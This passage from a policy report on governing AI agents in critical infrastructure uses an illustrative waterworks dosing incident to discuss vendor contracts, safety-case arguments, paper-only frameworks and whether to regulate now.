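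The same notice ended a council through which federal agencies and infrastructure owners coordinated on cyber attacks. CyberScoop reports that DHS is replacing that council with a programme called ANCHOR-CI, a forum for sharing information that does not succeed the AI board. Commentators still recommend the 2024 framework, for example in SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*. The waterworks can use the framework as a first list of who is responsible for what, but it is unlikely to keep pace with developments in agentic AI.

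### What to demand from vendors

CISA and ASD's ACSC go further than DHS on suppliers. They warn that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that vendors who aren't open about it can hide functions that connect to the outside or change engineering work. The table lists the agencies' main demands and ways the waterworks could check that a vendor has met them.

| Demand | Check at the waterworks |
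|---|---|
| Details of every AI feature, a list of software components, and where the model runs | Record every connection a new pump tries to make and compare it with the vendor's list |
| Notice if the vendor finds a sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action | Name a telephone that someone answers at night, and have the vendor send a test warning |
| Operator control over when AI features are on | Switch the feature off with the internet cable unplugged, and confirm that the pump still runs |
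| Operation on site, without constant access to the vendor's cloud | Run the dosing line for two days without the link |
| A written policy on plant data, including where the vendor stores it and whether it may train on it | Ask for the data the vendor holds on the plant |

These demands are binding only once they are in a contract, and the waterworks probably has no contract with the model developer. It buys from the integrator, which buys from the agent builder, which accepts the developer's standard terms. Suppose the developer discovers that its new model often misreads the word "isolated", and each company takes five working days to pass the warning on. The warning would reach the waterworks after three weeks, by which time the agent would have set 504 more doses. The waterworks should therefore ask each supplier to pass warnings on within a day and to show that its own suppliers have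 promised the same.

techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* also treats buying as the moment to exert control, since most infrastructure companies buy AI and do not build it. techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, adds that suppliers could reuse evidence between customers to cut costs. That works for facts about the agent, such as how it handles a missing reading. It works less well for an error rate, because the rate also depends on how this plant's technicians write their notes.

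### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes a claim specific enough to be wrong, presents evidence that an outsider can examine, such as test logs and failure data, and explains why that evidence supports the claim and which assumptions it needs. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The owner must persuade an assessor that the platform is safe, and completing a checklist is not enough.

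Suppose the waterworks wants to let the agent control the pump again, with an operator approving each dose. The waterworks claims that the agent's errors will send over-dosed water to homes less than once in 100,000 years, provided the agent runs the one model version that passed the tests. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Who supplies it | What would defeat it |
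|---|---|---|---|
| At most one set-point in 1,000 is harmful | 3,000 hours of shadow running without one | Waterworks and agent builder | A new model, new instructions, or contractors who write notes differently |
| The operator approves at most one harmful request in 10 | At most one approval among 50 invented harmful requests | Waterworks | The approval screen shows only the agent's own probes |
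| The limit check passes at most one harmful dose in 10 | The gate refused every forbidden command in tests | Integrator | Harmful doses that lie within the limits, or another route to the pump |
| The trip fails at most once in 10,000 demands | Failure data for its parts, and records of regular tests | Equipment vendor and waterworks | Someone bypasses the trip while the agent is running |

If the layers are independent, the figures multiply to one event in about 114,000 years, which seems to meet the claim, but an assessor should object to the third step. The tests show that the gate blocks forbidden doses, but not that nine in ten harmful doses are forbidden. On the night of the incident, the gate allowed all three of the agent's increases. Without credit for the limit check, over-dosed water would reach homes about once in 11,400 years, and the claim fails.

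The owner could repair the case by having the gate compare the agent's probes with the trip's, then testing the gate on harmful doses from simulated faults. If the gate refused all 30 of 30 such doses, the result would support the figure of one in 10. But the gate and the trip would then depend on the same probe, so the owner would need a third probe to take credit for both.

The safety case also assumes that the trip is independent of everything that can mislead the agent, because a shared bad reading would defeat both the trip and the limit check. Drawings can show that the trip has its own probe and wiring, and maintenance records can show that technicians calibrate it separately. The most convincing evidence is a test in which an engineer freezes the agent's readings, puts the trip's probe in an alkaline solution and watches the pump stop.

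The waterworks cannot prove on site that the trip fails only once in 10,000 demands. At two tests a year, it would need 15,000 years to collect 30,000 successes, so it relies on the vendor's data from many similar devices. That failure figure also allows only 53 minutes out of service a year, and a technician who bypasses the trip for a single eight-hour shift uses about nine times that allowance. The agent should lose control of the pump whenever anyone bypasses the trip.

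The claim covers only one model version, so the safety case lapses when the supplier changes the model. On the night of the incident, the case would have lapsed before the agent first raised the dose.

### What a certificate would add

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's routines, not its products. The agent's maker could therefore have followed its documented model-release procedure exactly that evening and could pass its next audit. The certificate would remain valid after the change of model, even if repeated overdoses occurred at a customer's plant. It can still serve as evidence in the safety case, for instance that the supplier has a working routine for warning its customers.

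People can also write a safety case without properly examining whether the system is safe. In 2006, a fuel leak caused a fire on a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who produced it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An owner whose agent has run for a year without trouble will be tempted to make the same assumption. Someone who gains nothing from approval should therefore try to refute the safety case.

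### Signs that a framework exists only on paper

An assessor who visits the waterworks can look for the following signs.

| Sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| The risk register is generic, with entries such as "AI may produce inaccurate outputs" | Which entry covers a misread maintenance note? |
| No document names a hazard | What exactly would hurt someone, and at what dose? |
| There is no safe state | What will the pump do if the agent stops now, and when did someone last try it? |
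| A person "oversees" the agent, with no response time | How long does a bad dose take to reach homes, and how long does the operator need to stop it? |
| The test results come from another model version | Which version is in this morning's log? |
| The evidence comes from another site | How do the water, the probes and the notes differ? |
| The agent's own explanations count as evidence | What test could have shown an explanation to be wrong? |
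| Every risk ends up "low" | What did the analysis change in the design? |

The response time matters because the claim "an operator monitors the agent" is too vague to test. The waterworks might instead write that over-dosed water takes two hours to pass through the storage tank and that the operator will stop the pump within 30 minutes of an alarm. An assessor can check the 30-minute limit by timing the operator's response on a night shift.

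Oversight should also vary with what is at stake. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues for bounded autonomy for AI in infrastructure, and matches four modes of oversight to sectors by task complexity, risk level and the severity of the consequences. If the waterworks uses the same sentence about human oversight for its dosing pump and its billing software, it probably copied that sentence from a template.

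The signs are grounds for suspicion but are not conclusive. A small plant may have a sound safety trip and a poor risk register. If the assessor can examine only one thing, it should be the trip.

### Acting now or waiting

In their Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues set out an agenda for making AI in American infrastructure more resilient, based on established practice for reducing the risks of new technology. They address their recommendations to every branch of federal and state government, to companies and to non-governmental bodies. Above all, they recommend acting now, while investment in AI is large enough to cover the cost of resilience measures.

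They add two reasons specific to AI. AI depends on the power, water and telecommunications systems that it is beginning to manage, so a failure in either can weaken the other. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which leaves fewer people able to step in. At the waterworks, if the owner had used the agent to justify an empty control room at night, nobody would have noticed at 00:20 that the pH was not moving.

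Others agree on the need for resilience but have different aims. The OT Cyber Coalition's 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic cyber security, AI-enabled defences and resilience during disruption. RAND (2026) argues that the wait-and-see approach to AI has failed to prepare society for shocks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) answers the worry that caution loses the race by comparing AI competition to a marathon won by whoever keeps the most benefit after losses from accidents. Jackson supports this argument with scenarios rather than measurements.

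The case against early rules is that they can entrench the wrong practice. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former senior CIA official, calls for mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure, including protection against prompt injection, a documented human override, logs of all autonomous actions, and isolation to limit the damage from a compromised agent. The waterworks could have met all four on the night of the incident. The override helped when the operator used it at 00:30, but none of the four requires the separate pH measurement that alerted the operator to the problem. A rule written today from security experience would probably have the same gap, and companies might then do only what the rule requires.

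Rules also outlast the technology they describe. The advice in IEC 61508 against using AI at SIL 2 and above dates from 2010, long before anyone proposed a language model for a control room. SC Media argues that rigid checklists "become obsolete before the ink dries" and prefers flexible, outcome-focused risk thresholds. Legally requiring a full safety case for the California grid operator's agents, which only prepare outage requests for human reviewers, would also delay useful automation for little gain in safety.

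These objections apply to rules that prescribe methods, and much less to rules that require results. A regulator could adopt two rules now. The first would require companies to register every AI system that can write to physical equipment and name the person responsible for it. The second would require them to make a safety case for each of these systems against a stated limit on harm, using whatever methods they can defend. Tools that only read data would need no safety case. The second rule would still be a heavy burden for a small waterworks, which might decide to keep its conventional controller. That would be a good outcome for setting an hourly dose of caustic soda.

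The register has to come first, because regulators cannot assess agents they do not know about. One of techUK's priorities for the British government is to map where infrastructure companies use AI and who is responsible for it. New York's utility regulators are already auditing how utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).
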